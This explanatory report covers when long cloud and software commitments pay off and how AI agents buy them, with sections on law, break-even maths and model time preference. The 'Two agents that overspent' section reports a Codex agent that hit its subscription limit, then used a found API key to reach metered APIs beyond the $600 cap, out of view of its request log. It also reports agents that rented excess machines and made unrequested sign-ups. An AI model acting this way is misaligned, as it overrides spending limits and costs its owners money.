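Adobe offers the free services only to US customers whose fee and monthly payments on the annual plan came to more than a month-to-month plan would have cost. At the prices in the table, someone who left after eight months would qualify, having paid $500 instead of $480, but someone who left after nine months would not, having paid $525 instead of $540.

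### Where the law helps

Automatic renewal is a form of negative option billing, in which the seller treats a customer's silence as consent (Rijo, *Explaining negative option billing*, 2026). The FTC adopted a broad "click-to-cancel" rule in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis, according to Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur* (2026).

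That brought back the original 1973 rule. Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* notes that it covers only prenotification plans, in which a seller announces each shipment and sends it unless the customer declines. The FTC started work on a replacement in March 2026 and took comments until 13 April, according to Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026).

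US customers still have some protection. Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) explains that the FTC has kept enforcing the main principles of the 2024 rule (clear terms, informed consent and simple cancellation) under older laws. The Adobe settlement was based on one of these, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act. States also have their own laws on automatic renewal. New York City has gone further since 1 October 2026 by requiring sellers to make a subscription as easy to cancel as to start, according to Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett's *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1* (2026). These rules help customers understand a commitment and stop it from renewing, but they don't generally entitle anyone to leave a properly disclosed annual plan for free.

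Consumers in the EU have a right to withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days. Under its *Refund Policy*, GoDaddy may charge them for services already provided, so the refund may be partial or zero. The right helps if the owner catches an agent's mistake quickly, but not if a project ends in its eighth month.

It also covers only consumers, people buying for purposes outside their trade or profession. A company whose agent buys an annual plan for its business generally can't use it and has to rely on the contract. GoDaddy refunds most annual plans within 30 days, but an annual Microsoft 365 plan only within seven. Customers who close their account lose the right to a refund, so an owner who is shutting down an agent and everything it bought should claim the refunds first.

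## When is a long commitment the cheapest choice?

A subscription that gives twelve months for the price of ten breaks even at ten months of use. The same arithmetic applies to any plan that the buyer pays for whether or not it uses the service. With a discount of *d*, the buyer pays 1 − *d* of what the whole term would cost on demand, so the plan saves money if the buyer uses the service for more than 1 − *d* of the term. The break-even point is 8.4 months for a one-year plan with a 30% discount, 18 months for a three-year plan with a 50% discount, and about ten months for a three-year plan with AWS's top discount of 72%.

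A company whose demand varies can apply this test to each machine separately. Suppose it runs ten machines around the clock and ten more for 12 hours every weekday. The second ten run for 60 of the week's 168 hours, or 36%. At a 50% discount, the company should commit to ten machines. At a 72% discount, it should commit to all 20, even though half of them would be idle most of the week.

A buyer who compares a plan only with the on-demand price can make the wrong choice when the seller offers several terms. At the prices of the eight-month project ($1,000 a month on demand, $700 on a one-year plan and $500 on a three-year plan), the three-year plan costs $18,000, the same as 18 months on demand. But a buyer who needed the service for 20 months could take a one-year plan, pay on demand for the other eight months, and spend $16,400. The three-year plan is the cheapest choice only if the need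 lasts more than 25.2 months. An agent that compared each plan only with the on-demand price would wrongly pick the three-year plan for needs of between 18 and 25 months.

### When nobody knows how long the need will last

Computer scientists study this situation as the ski-rental problem. *Controlling Tail Risk in Online Ski-Rental* (Dinitz, Im and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which a skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $*n*, and doesn't know how many days she will ski. The standard answer is to rent until the rent adds up to roughly the purchase price, and then buy. If she stops skiing before that, she has spent as little as possible. In the worst case, she stops just after buying and has spent about twice as much as she needed to.

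Some cloud reservations work more like the Bahncard, a discount card for German trains. A traveller pays a fixed price for the card and then a reduced fare on every trip for a year. Wang, Li and Liang (2013), in *To Reserve or Not to Reserve*, extended the Bahncard problem to a cloud customer whose need for machines changes unpredictably.

In the paper's model, a machine costs *p* an hour on demand. A reservation costs a one-time fee, set at 1, plus *αp* for each hour of use until it expires. The paper calls *α* the discount, which is misleading because *α* is the share of the hourly price that the customer still pays. An *α* of 0.49 means 51% off, so a lower *α* is a better deal.

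If a customer spends *c* on demand during one term, the same use would have cost 1 + *αc* with a reservation. The two are equal when *c* is

*β* = 1/(1 − *α*)

In February 2013, Amazon charged $0.08 an hour for a small machine on demand. A one-year reservation cost $69 upfront and $0.039 an hour. Each hour of use saved 4.1 cents, so a customer needed about 1,683 hours, or 70 days of continuous use, to recover the $69. Those hours would have cost about $134.63 on demand, which is *β* in dollars.

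The paper's deterministic algorithm uses this break-even point without any forecast:

1. Run everything on demand by default.
2. Each hour, look back over one full term and count the hours in which the customer needed at least one more machine than its reservations covered.
3. If those hours cost more than *β* at the on-demand price, reserve one machine.
4. Count the new reservation as available for the next term. Also add it to the record of the past term, as if the customer had owned it all along, so that the same hours can't justify a second purchase.
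5. Repeat the check until it no longer calls for a purchase, and meet any remaining demand on demand.

So the customer buys a reservation only when one would already have paid for itself. The worst case for a single machine is that the need ends immediately after the purchase. At the 2013 prices, the customer would then have spent $203.63 ($134.63 on demand plus the $69 fee) when $134.63 would have been enough. That is 1.51 times the optimum, and the general ratio is (*β* + 1)/*β* = 2 − *α*.

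Wang and colleagues prove that the same guarantee holds for any number of machines. Their algorithm never buys more reservations than a customer with perfect foresight would, and its total cost exceeds that customer's by at most one fee per reservation that customer would buy. Those fees make up at most a share 1 − *α* of the optimal cost, so the total can't exceed 2 − *α* times the optimum. No deterministic rule can guarantee a lower multiple, because earlier work proved that limit for the Bahncard.

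The paper also reports a test of the algorithm on 29 days of records from 933 users of Google's computing clusters, with the one-year term shortened to six days to fit the data. Across all the users, the algorithm cost significantly less than running everything on demand or reserving everything. A customer who can forecast demand a few weeks ahead can include those weeks in the count, which helps in practice but doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee.

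Most current cloud commitments charge for idle hours too, so *α* is effectively zero and the rule guarantees only that the buyer pays at most twice the optimal cost, as in the ski-rental problem. With the $700 one-year plan, a buyer following the rule would commit only after spending $8,400 on demand, which takes 8.4 months, so it would never commit during an eight-month project. AWS bases its purchase recommendations on at most the past 60 days of usage, so it can recommend a commitment much earlier.

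### Averages and bad outcomes

A customer can lower expected cost by choosing the purchase threshold at random. Wang and colleagues' second algorithm draws a threshold between zero and *β*, with higher values more likely, and then follows the same steps. Its expected cost is at most *e*/(*e* − 1 + *α*) times the optimum, or 1.23 times at the 2013 prices. When *α* is zero, the bound is 1.58, compared with 2 for the deterministic rule.

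But the better average comes with a greater risk of a very bad result. Dinitz and colleagues calculate that if the ski season ends halfway to the break-even day, a skier who randomises has about a 37% chance of paying more than twice the optimum. This is the chance that she has already bought the skis, which cost twice as much as renting for the days she skied. A skier who always waits for the break-even day never pays more than twice the optimum.

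Suppose the skier refuses ever to pay more than three times the optimal cost. If she buys on day *i* and stops skiing at once, she pays about *i* + *n* instead of *i*, so she has to rent until at least day *n*/2. This limit raises the best expected ratio from 1.58 to about 1.68, a modest increase for ruling out the worst outcomes. If she accepts a small chance of breaking her limit, the best strategy becomes surprisingly complicated, because her probability of buying grows for a while, drops to zero and then starts growing again, possibly many times.

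Whether an owner should care about the average depends on how many purchases it makes. A company with agents buying for hundreds of unrelated projects will probably end up near the average. An owner with one project gets one outcome, and may reasonably prefer a rule with a higher expected cost and a smaller possible loss. The instruction "Get the lowest expected total cost" doesn't include that preference.

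### Choosing between one year and three

The guarantee of paying at most twice the optimum applies only to a choice between on-demand use and one kind of reservation. Suppose a buyer paid on demand for 18 months, bought the $18,000 three-year plan and stopped using the service the next day. It would have spent $36,000. A one-year plan followed by six months on demand would have cost $14,400, so the buyer paid 2.5 times the optimum.

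*The Multi-shop Ski Rental Problem* (Ai, Huang and colleagues, 2014) studies a skier who chooses among shops with different prices for renting and buying. The best randomized strategy assigns only one shop to each possible buying time. The later she buys, the higher that shop's purchase price is relative to its rental price. This suggests starting with smaller commitments and moving to larger ones as the need persists. However, the model fits cloud terms only loosely because its purchases never expire.

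Their paper also reproduces an old Amazon price list that shows how much the risk of a long commitment depends on the way a plan charges. A medium machine cost $0.145 an hour on demand, $161 upfront plus $0.09 an hour for one year, or $243 upfront plus $0.079 an hour for three years. If the customer paid the hourly price only for hours it used, eight months of continuous use would have cost $847 on demand, $687 with the one-year plan and $704 with the three-year plan. A customer who needed the machine for eight months would then have lost only $17 by choosing three years instead of one. Long commitments became riskier when sellers began charging for every hour of the term, whether or not the customer used it.

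### A constant chance of stopping

The stopping chance can also determine whether a one-year or a three-year plan is cheaper. Let *s* be the chance that the need ends within a year, and suppose the risk is the same at every moment. The prices are the same as before, so the discounts are 30% for one year and 50% for three. The owner can't resell a plan, and we ignore interest for now.

On demand, a full year costs $12,000, but the owner stops paying when the need ends. The expected share of the year for which it pays is

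−*s* / ln(1 − *s*)

The one-year plan costs 70% of a full year on demand, so the two cost the same when this share is 0.7. That happens when *s* is about 53%. If *s* is higher, paying on demand is cheaper.

An owner who renews one-year plans pays $8,400 at the start. The owner pays again after one year if the need continues, which has probability *r* = 1 − *s*, and again after two years with probability *r*². The expected total is $8,400 × (1 + *r* + *r*²), compared with $18,000 for the three-year plan. The two are equal when 1 + *r* + *r*² = 2.143, so *r* is about 0.68 and the yearly stopping chance *s* is about 32%. A project still running after three years faces the same choice again, so comparing one three-year period is enough.

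| Yearly chance of stopping | On demand | One-year plans, renewed | Three-year plan | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $30,865 | $22,764 | $18,000 | Three-year |
| 20% | $26,243 | $20,496 | $18,000 | Three-year |
| 30% | $22,104 | $18,396 | $18,000 | Three-year |
| 40% | $18,417 | $16,464 | $18,000 | One-year |
| 50% | $15,148 | $14,700 | $18,000 | One-year |
| 60% | $12,258 | $13,104 | $18,000 | On demand |

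A long commitment can therefore be the right choice even when the project will probably end early. With a 30% chance of stopping each year, the project has only a 34% chance of lasting three years, yet the three-year plan has the lowest expected cost. There is a 51% chance that the project ends within two years, in which case one-year plans would have been cheaper. An owner who judged the agent by final costs would count about half of these purchases as mistakes, even if the agent chose correctly every time.

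An agent that only wants to save money should choose shorter commitments as the chance of stopping rises, going from three years to one year to none. An observer can use this pattern to help test the agent's motive. The stopping chances at which the cheapest plan changes depend on the discounts. If the three-year discount were 60% instead of 50%, the three-year plan would be cheapest up to a stopping chance of about 52%, and there would be almost no range in which one-year plans were cheapest.

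The risk in a long commitment is that the owner will stop needing the service. If the owner shuts down the agent but another agent takes over the same work on the same server, the plan is as good a purchase as before.

### What is waiting worth?

If a project's risk of ending is constant, its owner learns nothing by waiting, because a project that has survived three months has the same prospects as it had on the first day. A commitment that would be worth buying later is therefore worth buying now.

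Projects often have a date on which the owner will know much more. Suppose the owner will review a project after three months and, if it passes, run it for 36 months in total. Buying the three-year plan today costs $18,000. The owner could instead pay $3,000 at on-demand rates until the review and buy the plan only if the project passes. If the project has a 50% chance of passing, waiting has an expected cost of $12,000. Waiting is cheaper than buying today whenever the chance of cancellation is above one in six.

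Economists call the ability to postpone a purchase like this a real option. The option has value, which a buyer gives up by committing. An agent under pressure to lower the monthly bill may overlook that value, because three months on demand cost $1,500 more than three months on the plan. Sometimes keeping the option costs almost nothing, as when the owner of a .com name waits for notice of a price rise before extending the registration.

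*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) derives a general rule for such decisions, which is to wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate and act when the two rates are equal. The discount rate includes hazards, meaning any risk that the reward will disappear before it is collected. The calculation with *s* has the same structure, since a payment due in two years counts for only *r*² of its face value. The owner awaiting a review gains information by waiting, and has little reason to wait once the review is over.

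### The interest rate in an upfront price

When a commitment is binding whether the customer pays upfront or monthly, paying upfront amounts to lending the seller money. Suppose a seller takes 5% off the $18,000 plan for paying at the start. The customer then pays $17,100 now instead of $500 at the end of each month for 36 months, and earns about 3.4% a year on the money. The same 5% off an $8,400 one-year plan earns about 10% a year, because the customer pays about six months early on average instead of 18.

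An owner who borrows at 8% should therefore prepay the one-year plan but not the three-year plan. An agent that adds up the payments without considering when they are due will prepay both.

If the owner can cancel the monthly plan, prepaying gives up the right to stop as well as the use of the money, and the discount has to make up for both. Two free months in an annual software subscription can therefore be a poor deal, even though they would amount to a very high interest rate on a loan.

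### Prices that fall and prices that rise

A three-year plan also fixes the price. If the price of a one-year plan changes by a factor *g* each year, the expected cost of renewing becomes $8,400 × (1 + *gr* + (*gr*)²). The three-year plan is cheaper than renewing only if *gr* is above 0.68. At constant prices, this means the chance of stopping must be below 32%. That limit drops to 15% if prices fall by 20% a year and rises to 43% if they increase by 20% a year. For a project that is certain to continue, a price fall of 32% a year reduces the expected cost of renewing as much as a 32% chance of stopping does at constant prices.

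GPU prices have moved by more than this in both directions. From 1 June 2025, AWS cut the on-demand price of its P5 machines, which use Nvidia's H100 chip, by 44%, according to *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances* (2025). It also cut Savings Plans prices, but only for purchases that took effect after 4 June. A customer who had committed in May at a 30% discount still paid 70% of the old price, while new customers paid 56% of it without a commitment.

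One price cut of that size can make one-year plans cheaper than a three-year plan, even for a project that is sure to last all three years. If the price of the $8,400 one-year plan fell 44% before the first renewal and then stayed the same, three one-year plans in a row would cost $17,808, slightly less than the three-year plan.

Prices in the wider rental market fell further. BCG, a consultancy, reports that the hourly price of an H100 dropped from a peak of about $8 in early 2024 to $1.96 in late 2025, then rose to $2.64 in April 2026. A buyer who locked in half the peak price for three years in early 2024 would have been paying about twice the market rate by late 2025.

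In 2026, buyers who waited to reserve GPU machines on AWS paid more. AWS sells prepaid, fixed-period reservations of these machines, called Capacity Blocks, at prices it adjusts to supply and demand. In January, the price of a machine with eight H200 chips rose from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in most regions, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026) reported a second rise of about 20% on 1 July, which took the price to $47.76, 38% more than at the start of the year.

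Even prices for the same machine can move in opposite directions. An eight-chip H100 machine in Ohio cost $31.46 an hour as a Capacity Block in March 2025 and $41.53 after the July 2026 rise, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. Between those dates, AWS cut the on-demand price by 44%. An agent that looked at only one price would have misjudged the trend in the other.

Rental prices for Nvidia's newer B200 chip have risen less on longer contracts. From May to November 2026, they went up 28% on the spot market, 22% on 12-month contracts and 14% on 24-month contracts, according to figures from the data company Silicon Data in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Sellers may expect part of the rise to be temporary, in which case a buyer shouldn't assume prices will keep climbing for the whole term.

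Short-term price movements are also a poor guide, since an agent that based a two-year commitment on the last month's trend could easily have chosen either way. H100 rental prices rose about 22% in the month to early September, from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour (정, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 2026). In one week of November, the B200's rental price rose 4.7% while that of the more powerful B300 fell 5.7% (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

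### When waiting means going without

All these calculations assume that the buyer can get a machine on demand, which is not always true. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says AWS's large blocks of committed capacity are mostly sold out through 2027, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). AWS still keeps some capacity for on-demand customers, but users report trouble getting even ordinary machines, a problem that a discount plan usually wouldn't solve.

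Deciding whether to make a long commitment is particularly hard for scientists. *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (Sochat and Milroy, 2025) describes researchers who need a large cluster a few times a month and pay for it from one-off grants. Their use is too low and their funding too uncertain for a long commitment. But on-demand machines are often unavailable at the scale they need, and one project paid $4,000 while waiting for machines that never arrived.

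Short reservations can be a good compromise. When Sochat and Milroy wrote, an eight-chip H100 machine cost at least $55.04 an hour on demand and $31.46 as a Capacity Block. At those prices, the block is cheaper for anyone who uses the machine for more than 57% of the reserved hours. The commitment can also last only days, as in AWS's pricing example, which covers 48 hours.

Companies that fear shortages can also buy far more than they use. Some GPU clusters run at as little as 5% of capacity, according to BCG, which says that large buyers sign long contracts before they know how much they will need. At 5% use, only a discount above 95% would save money. Buying this much may still be sensible if running out would cost more than the idle chips. An agent told only to save money can't judge that unless its owner tells it what a shortage would cost.

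Buyers of the newest chips may have no short option. *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era* (Stevens, 2026) quotes Aran Khanna, chief executive of Archera, as saying that getting a B300 takes a two-year commitment with 25% to 30% paid upfront. Khanna has a reason to stress the risk of paying for unused capacity, because Archera sells insurance against it. The customer makes a longer commitment to get a bigger discount, and Archera keeps part of the discount and pays for whatever the customer doesn't use. If an insured three-year plan still saved 35% on the hours used after Archera took its share, it would cost less than an uninsured one-year plan with a 30% discount, however likely the customer was to stop early.

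## Which AI agents can already make these purchases?

Most AI products built to cut cloud bills can only recommend commitments for a person to buy. Most agents that can buy things on their own are general-purpose coding agents. What an agent can buy depends less on its intended job than on the access keys and payment methods its owner gives it.

### Agents that only recommend

In June 2026, AWS (2026) released a preview of its FinOps Agent, named after the industry's term for managing cloud spending. The agent answers questions about costs, investigates unexpected charges and passes on recommendations, including for Savings Plans, but can't act on them. The permissions that AWS (2026) lists in the user guide let the agent read advice on buying Savings Plans and Reserved Instances, but not buy either. It can affect outside systems only by opening or commenting on tickets in Jira, a work-tracking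 program, and by posting messages in Slack.

A person has to approve any ticket the agent proposes in a chat, but scheduled tasks can open tickets without this approval because the customer authorises them in advance.

An agent that only recommends purchases can still lead its owner to make a bad one. The FinOps Agent does no optimization analysis itself, but summarises recommendations from Cost Optimization Hub and another AWS tool. The Hub typically recommends three-year plans paid upfront, so the agent could open a ticket suggesting one for the eight-month project, and a busy engineer might buy it. Customers can give the agent files about their organisation, so an owner could reduce this risk by listing when each project ends.

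In October 2025, IBM researchers tested a similar agent (Vo, Kesarwani and colleagues, *FinOps Agent*, 2025). Its task was to review cost-saving recommendations to make room in an existing budget for a new product. It consisted of three language-model agents, which handled planning, data collection and analysis. They had six tools for retrieving data, including one that returned suggestions for new commitments. The data were invented but modeled on two real IBM products. Two FinOps experts helped define the plan the agents should follow. Each of five models attempted the task ten times.

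| Model | Plans that matched the experts' | Data retrievals completed | Runs with a valid recommendation record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 59% | 100% |
| Granite 8B | 100% | 28% | 60% |
| Mistral Large | 60% | 55% | 80% |
| Llama 405B | 35% | 16% | 60% |

Vo and colleagues conclude that the better models performed about as well as a real practitioner. The last column, which they call "recommendation accuracy", is weak support for that. It counts the runs that produced a valid record in ServiceNow, a system for tracking IT work, whether or not the advice would have saved any money. GPT-4o mini got a perfect score even though about two-fifths of its data retrievals failed. Today's models are much stronger than these five and would probably retrieve more of the data, but a company still couldn't tell from this score whether a recommended commitment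 suited its needs.

### Deleting a disk is easier to undo

AWS suggests that customers introduce automation in four tiers:

1. **Read-only insights.** The software explains a cost or finds a possible saving.
2. **Simple changes with approval.** A person clicks to approve an action, such as deleting an idle disk.
3. **Rules set in advance.** The software deletes idle disks regularly, except those the customer has excluded.
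4. **Autonomy with boundaries.** An agent works continuously within the permissions the customer has given it.

AWS places its FinOps Agent in the fourth tier, where the example tasks are monitoring, reporting and opening tickets. Although this agent has the most autonomy, it has less power to make changes than the disk-cleaning software in the lower tiers.

AWS also assures customers that automated actions are easy to reverse, giving the example of an agent that deletes an idle disk and then restores it from a backup. But a Savings Plan purchase can be reversed only during a short return window, after which the owner owes the rest of the term. For these plans, AWS offers a Purchase Analyzer that simulates how a plan would affect costs before the customer commits.

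DevToCash's *Build a Savings Plans Coverage Agent* (2026), a guide for engineers, makes the same distinction and does not let the agent make the purchase. Ordinary code reads the company's past usage and existing plans and calculates an hourly commitment that the company can defend, and a person then queues the purchase.

According to DevToCash, Savings Plans cover only 30% to 50% of usage in most accounts, often for years, because nobody wants to be blamed for a bad commitment. It gives the example of someone who commits to $18 an hour just before another team moves half the work to cheaper Spot machines. Over three years, that commitment would cost $473,040. Fear of blame probably makes people commit too little. An agent told to get the lowest unit price doesn't fear blame, so letting it decide could lead to buying too much instead.

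### Services that buy for the customer

A program without a language model can buy commitments by estimating future use from past bills, comparing the available plans and placing an order. The reservation algorithm of Wang and colleagues could buy them without even a forecast. ProsperOps advertises a service that manages customers' cloud commitments automatically, so nobody has to approve each purchase.

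These statistical optimizers carry different risks from language-model agents. An optimizer that uses only past bills can't account for a project ending next month, while a language-model agent could find the end date in the project plan. But the optimizer can buy only the products its programmers included. A language-model agent with broad access can misread an instruction, or solve a problem with a purchase that nobody had considered.

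When use falls, the owner normally bears the loss, whichever kind of software bought the plan. Archera, which insures commitments, offers to take over most of that loss. In an interview reported in *Savings plans get insurance backing for AI startups* (Anthony, 2026), Archera's chief executive, Aran Khanna, said that customers must keep a commitment for an initial 30 days. After that, they get cash back in any month the commitment goes unused. Archera covers AWS and Azure, and added Google Cloud in August 2026.

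If Archera insured the three-year plan in the eight-month example, it would cover the 28 unused payments, or $14,000, in return for its share of the discount. The owner would depend on Archera being able to pay. Archera says a 200-year-old US insurer backs the guarantee, which should help, but Archera is describing its own product.

The guarantee also covers only unused capacity. If an agent kept its own software running on the server after the project ended, the capacity would still be in use, and the owner would presumably get nothing back.

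### How an agent can open an account and buy a domain

Since 30 April 2026, AI agents have been able to create accounts, start paid subscriptions and register domains with Cloudflare, which sells domains and website hosting. Cloudflare and the payments company Stripe designed the protocol that agents use to do this (Cloudflare, 2026).

A person first installs Stripe's command-line tool, logs in and starts a project. They might then ask a coding agent to build a website and put it on a new domain. The protocol has three parts:

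1. **Discovery.** The agent runs a command that returns a catalogue of services from Cloudflare and other providers. It chooses what it needs, so the user doesn't have to know what is on offer.
2. **Authorization.** Stripe confirms the user's identity to Cloudflare. If the user has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare creates one automatically. If they do, they go through a standard login step to give the agent access. Cloudflare then returns credentials, which Stripe's tool stores and the agent can use.
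3. **Payment.** Stripe sends Cloudflare a token that lets it charge the user. The agent never sees the card number.

The user must accept Cloudflare's terms and may have to add a payment method. The process requires no other human step, although the agent can ask for approval.

By default, Stripe lets an agent spend at most $100 a month with any one provider. That is low enough to stop most expensive mistakes, but an agent using five providers could still spend $500 a month. The limit would also allow some purchases that cover many years. At the wholesale fee of $10.97 a year, it would block a ten-year .com registration ($109.70) but not an eight-year one ($87.76). It also doesn't restrict how many months a subscription commits the owner to.

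The owner should at least be able to find any domain the agent bought, because the Cloudflare account belongs to the email address they use with Stripe.

Any platform whose users are signed in can take Stripe's place in the protocol, vouching for those users and passing on their payments. Such a platform could presumably choose a different spending limit. GoDaddy, like Cloudflare, is a registrar that sells to software.

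### Two agents that overspent

Agents can spend money without a special protocol if they can reach an owner's cloud account or keys. In May 2026, an agent ran up a $6,531.30 AWS bill while trying to map DN42, a network where hobbyists practise the technology behind the internet. Lan Tian, a member of the network, gives a first-hand account in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026). According to this account, the agent asked to join on 9 May and wrote that its user had set a deadline for the following week, when its AWS key would expire.

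InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent rented five large machines with 48 virtual processors each, plus other services, for a job that DN42 members thought a $5-a-month server could handle. The agent then applied its set-up template repeatedly, which duplicated everything. The operator found out about a day later, when AWS charged their card. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894.

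The key's expiry date would have offered less protection than it seems to. An expired key stops an agent from renting more machines, but those it has already rented keep running and incurring charges until someone turns them off.

In July, a coding agent started spending money after it reached a limit meant to stop it. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026), the developer dev112 describes splitting a large image and video analysis job among ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The developer paid for Codex through a ChatGPT subscription and had told each session to keep working until its batch was complete. One session used up its subscription allowance and wrote scripts that used a key from a settings file in the same folder to send the work to OpenAI's pay-per-use API.

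The scripts made 1,917 requests in one day, which cost about $453. They also used a key for Google's Gemini models, which added an unknown amount. OpenAI's bill for July came to $812.47, although the developer had set a $600 limit. Codex's request log didn't show the charges because separate programs that the agent had written made the calls.

The developer had forbidden Codex to use ChatGPT's website but hadn't mentioned the metered interface. They expected Codex to ask before spending money because another coding agent, Claude Code, had always done so for them. Whether an agent asks first can therefore depend on the product, and an owner who switches products may not notice the difference until the bill arrives.

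Both agents were trying to finish a task rather than save money. All their spending was also on demand, so the charges ended when the machines and scripts stopped. Under a long commitment, the payments would have continued after the agent was stopped.

A commitment could also have been harder to notice. A three-year Savings Plan at 25 cents an hour with no upfront payment costs $6,570 in total, slightly more than the original DN42 bill, but only $6 a day, which might not trigger any alert. According to InfoQ, the DN42 agent had full access to its operator's AWS account, which normally includes permission to buy Savings Plans.

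### Has an agent bought a long commitment unasked?

No documented case of an AI agent buying a multi-year commitment without being asked seems to be public as of early December 2026.

The nearest example is an anecdote in *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services*. Smith (2026) reports that Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer. The agent fixed it and also signed him up for AWS services he hadn't requested. Smith gives no price or contract length, so these may have been ordinary on-demand services. The story also helps promote a tool Solo.io released for controlling what agents do on employees' laptops.

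The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that such purchases don't happen. The two overspends came to light because the owners got unexpectedly large bills, but a commitment with no upfront payment may make the next bill smaller. A company that discovered an unwanted three-year plan might also find another use for it rather than publicise the mistake.

### Who has to pay?

In a reply to a comment on the Codex incident, dev112 wrote that "nothing in the stack distinguishes can from may". The law does distinguish between what an agent is able to do and what it is allowed to do, but that may not help an owner whose agent has bought the wrong plan.

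Under US agency law, a contract made by a human agent binds the person they represent if the agent had actual or apparent authority. Actual authority comes from what that person told the agent they could do, and apparent authority from what that person led the seller to believe. An employee who breaks a private spending rule can therefore bind the company if the company gave the seller reasonable grounds to think the employee was allowed to buy.

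The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of US law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. On that view, when an AI agent buys something, its owner has made the purchase, much as if they had clicked the button themselves.

Laws on electronic contracts generally support the seller too. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, programs can form a contract even if no person has looked at the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also allows contracts formed by "electronic agents" if the program's action is legally attributable to the person being bound. Neither law specifies what happens when a program doesn't follow its owner's instructions.

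The uniform act lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's automated system, if the system gave them no chance to correct the error. That could help someone who typed the wrong quantity, but probably not a company whose own agent deliberately chose a three-year plan.

Suppose the owner had told the agent never to commit for more than a month, and it bought the three-year plan anyway. The seller would have seen a valid account, a working payment method and no sign of the restriction, so it would have a strong argument that the owner must pay. The owner would have a better case if the seller had known about the restriction. Few such cases have reached the courts, so the outcome is uncertain.

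Sellers' terms often put the responsibility on the customer. AWS makes users of its FinOps Agent responsible for all decisions and actions based on its output. After the Codex incident, OpenAI closed the developer's first support case without compensation, citing its terms of service, and Google's support team gave the same answer about the Gemini charges. AWS did cut the DN42 operator's bill by 71%, but owners can't count on such a reduction.

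Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 as a way to prove what a user had authorised, which could settle some disputes. If the user is present for a purchase, they sign a digital record of the exact items and price. Otherwise, they sign a record beforehand with conditions for the agent, such as a price limit.

These records can show whether a purchase was within the limits the owner signed, but not whether the owner can leave the contract early or who should bear the loss if an authorised purchase turns out badly. If the owner of the eight-month project had signed a limit of $600 a month and said nothing about the term, the three-year plan at $500 a month would comply. The record could then help the seller collect the 28 payments left after the project ended.

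## How do language models choose between paying now and paying later?

An agent should decide whether to take a discount for paying upfront based on what having the money now is worth to its owner, but its choice may depend on the model's own time preference, meaning how much less it values a sum the longer it has to wait. Several research groups have measured time preference in language models with a method that economists and psychologists use on people.

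A researcher offers a choice between $100 now and a larger sum in a year, then repeats the question with different sums. Someone who takes the $100 when the later sum is $106 but waits for $108 has a discount rate of about 7% a year. A lower rate means more patience. A more patient buyer minds paying early less, so they will prepay for a smaller discount.

### $100 now or more later

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025 to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. For the one-year delay, the larger sum ranged from $101 to $120 in one-dollar steps. The researchers asked each question 20 times, swapped the order of the options in half of those trials, and then estimated the annual rate that best matched each model's choices.

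The rates ranged from 3.8% to 11.4%, and 14 of the 16 models had rates of 7.5% or less. For six of these rates, the table shows the smallest discount at which a buyer with that rate should pay for a plan upfront instead of in equal payments at the end of each month. The calculation assumes that a model applies the same rate to money it pays as to money it receives, which nobody seems to have checked.

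| Model | Fitted annual rate | Discount needed to prepay one year | Discount needed to prepay three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 2.6% | 7.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 3.5% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 5.9% | 15.7% |

With a 5% discount, only the first four of the six models should prepay for a one-year plan. None should prepay for three years.

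These differences hardly matter to whether a model should commit at all. On-demand capacity costs on average 2.1 times as much as a three-year savings plan, according to *Shaved Ice* (2025), a study of how much cloud capacity to commit to. A buyer certain to need a machine for three years, who paid for the whole plan on the first day, would earn more than 70% a year on the money. Even the least patient of the 16 models should accept that return. But the $100 questions leave out the risk that the buyer will stop needing the machine early, because in those questions the later sum always arrives.

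Fish and colleagues also tested whether a model can set its own preference aside. They told 15 of the models that the user wanted choices consistent with a particular interest rate, between 1% and 20%, and offered sums close to the point where the right answer changes. The models chose correctly 94% to 100% of the time, so an owner who borrows at 8% can probably just tell the agent that rate. But each question involved only one later payment, while a three-year plan billed monthly has 36.

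### One model, three different results

A single rate may be the wrong way to describe a model's choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offered models $1,000 now or between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay they estimated the later sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. They then fitted two curves to the results. On an exponential curve, a dollar that arrives after *t* years is worth

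*e*^(−*rt*)

so its value falls at the same rate every year. On a hyperbolic curve it is worth

1/(1 + *kt*)

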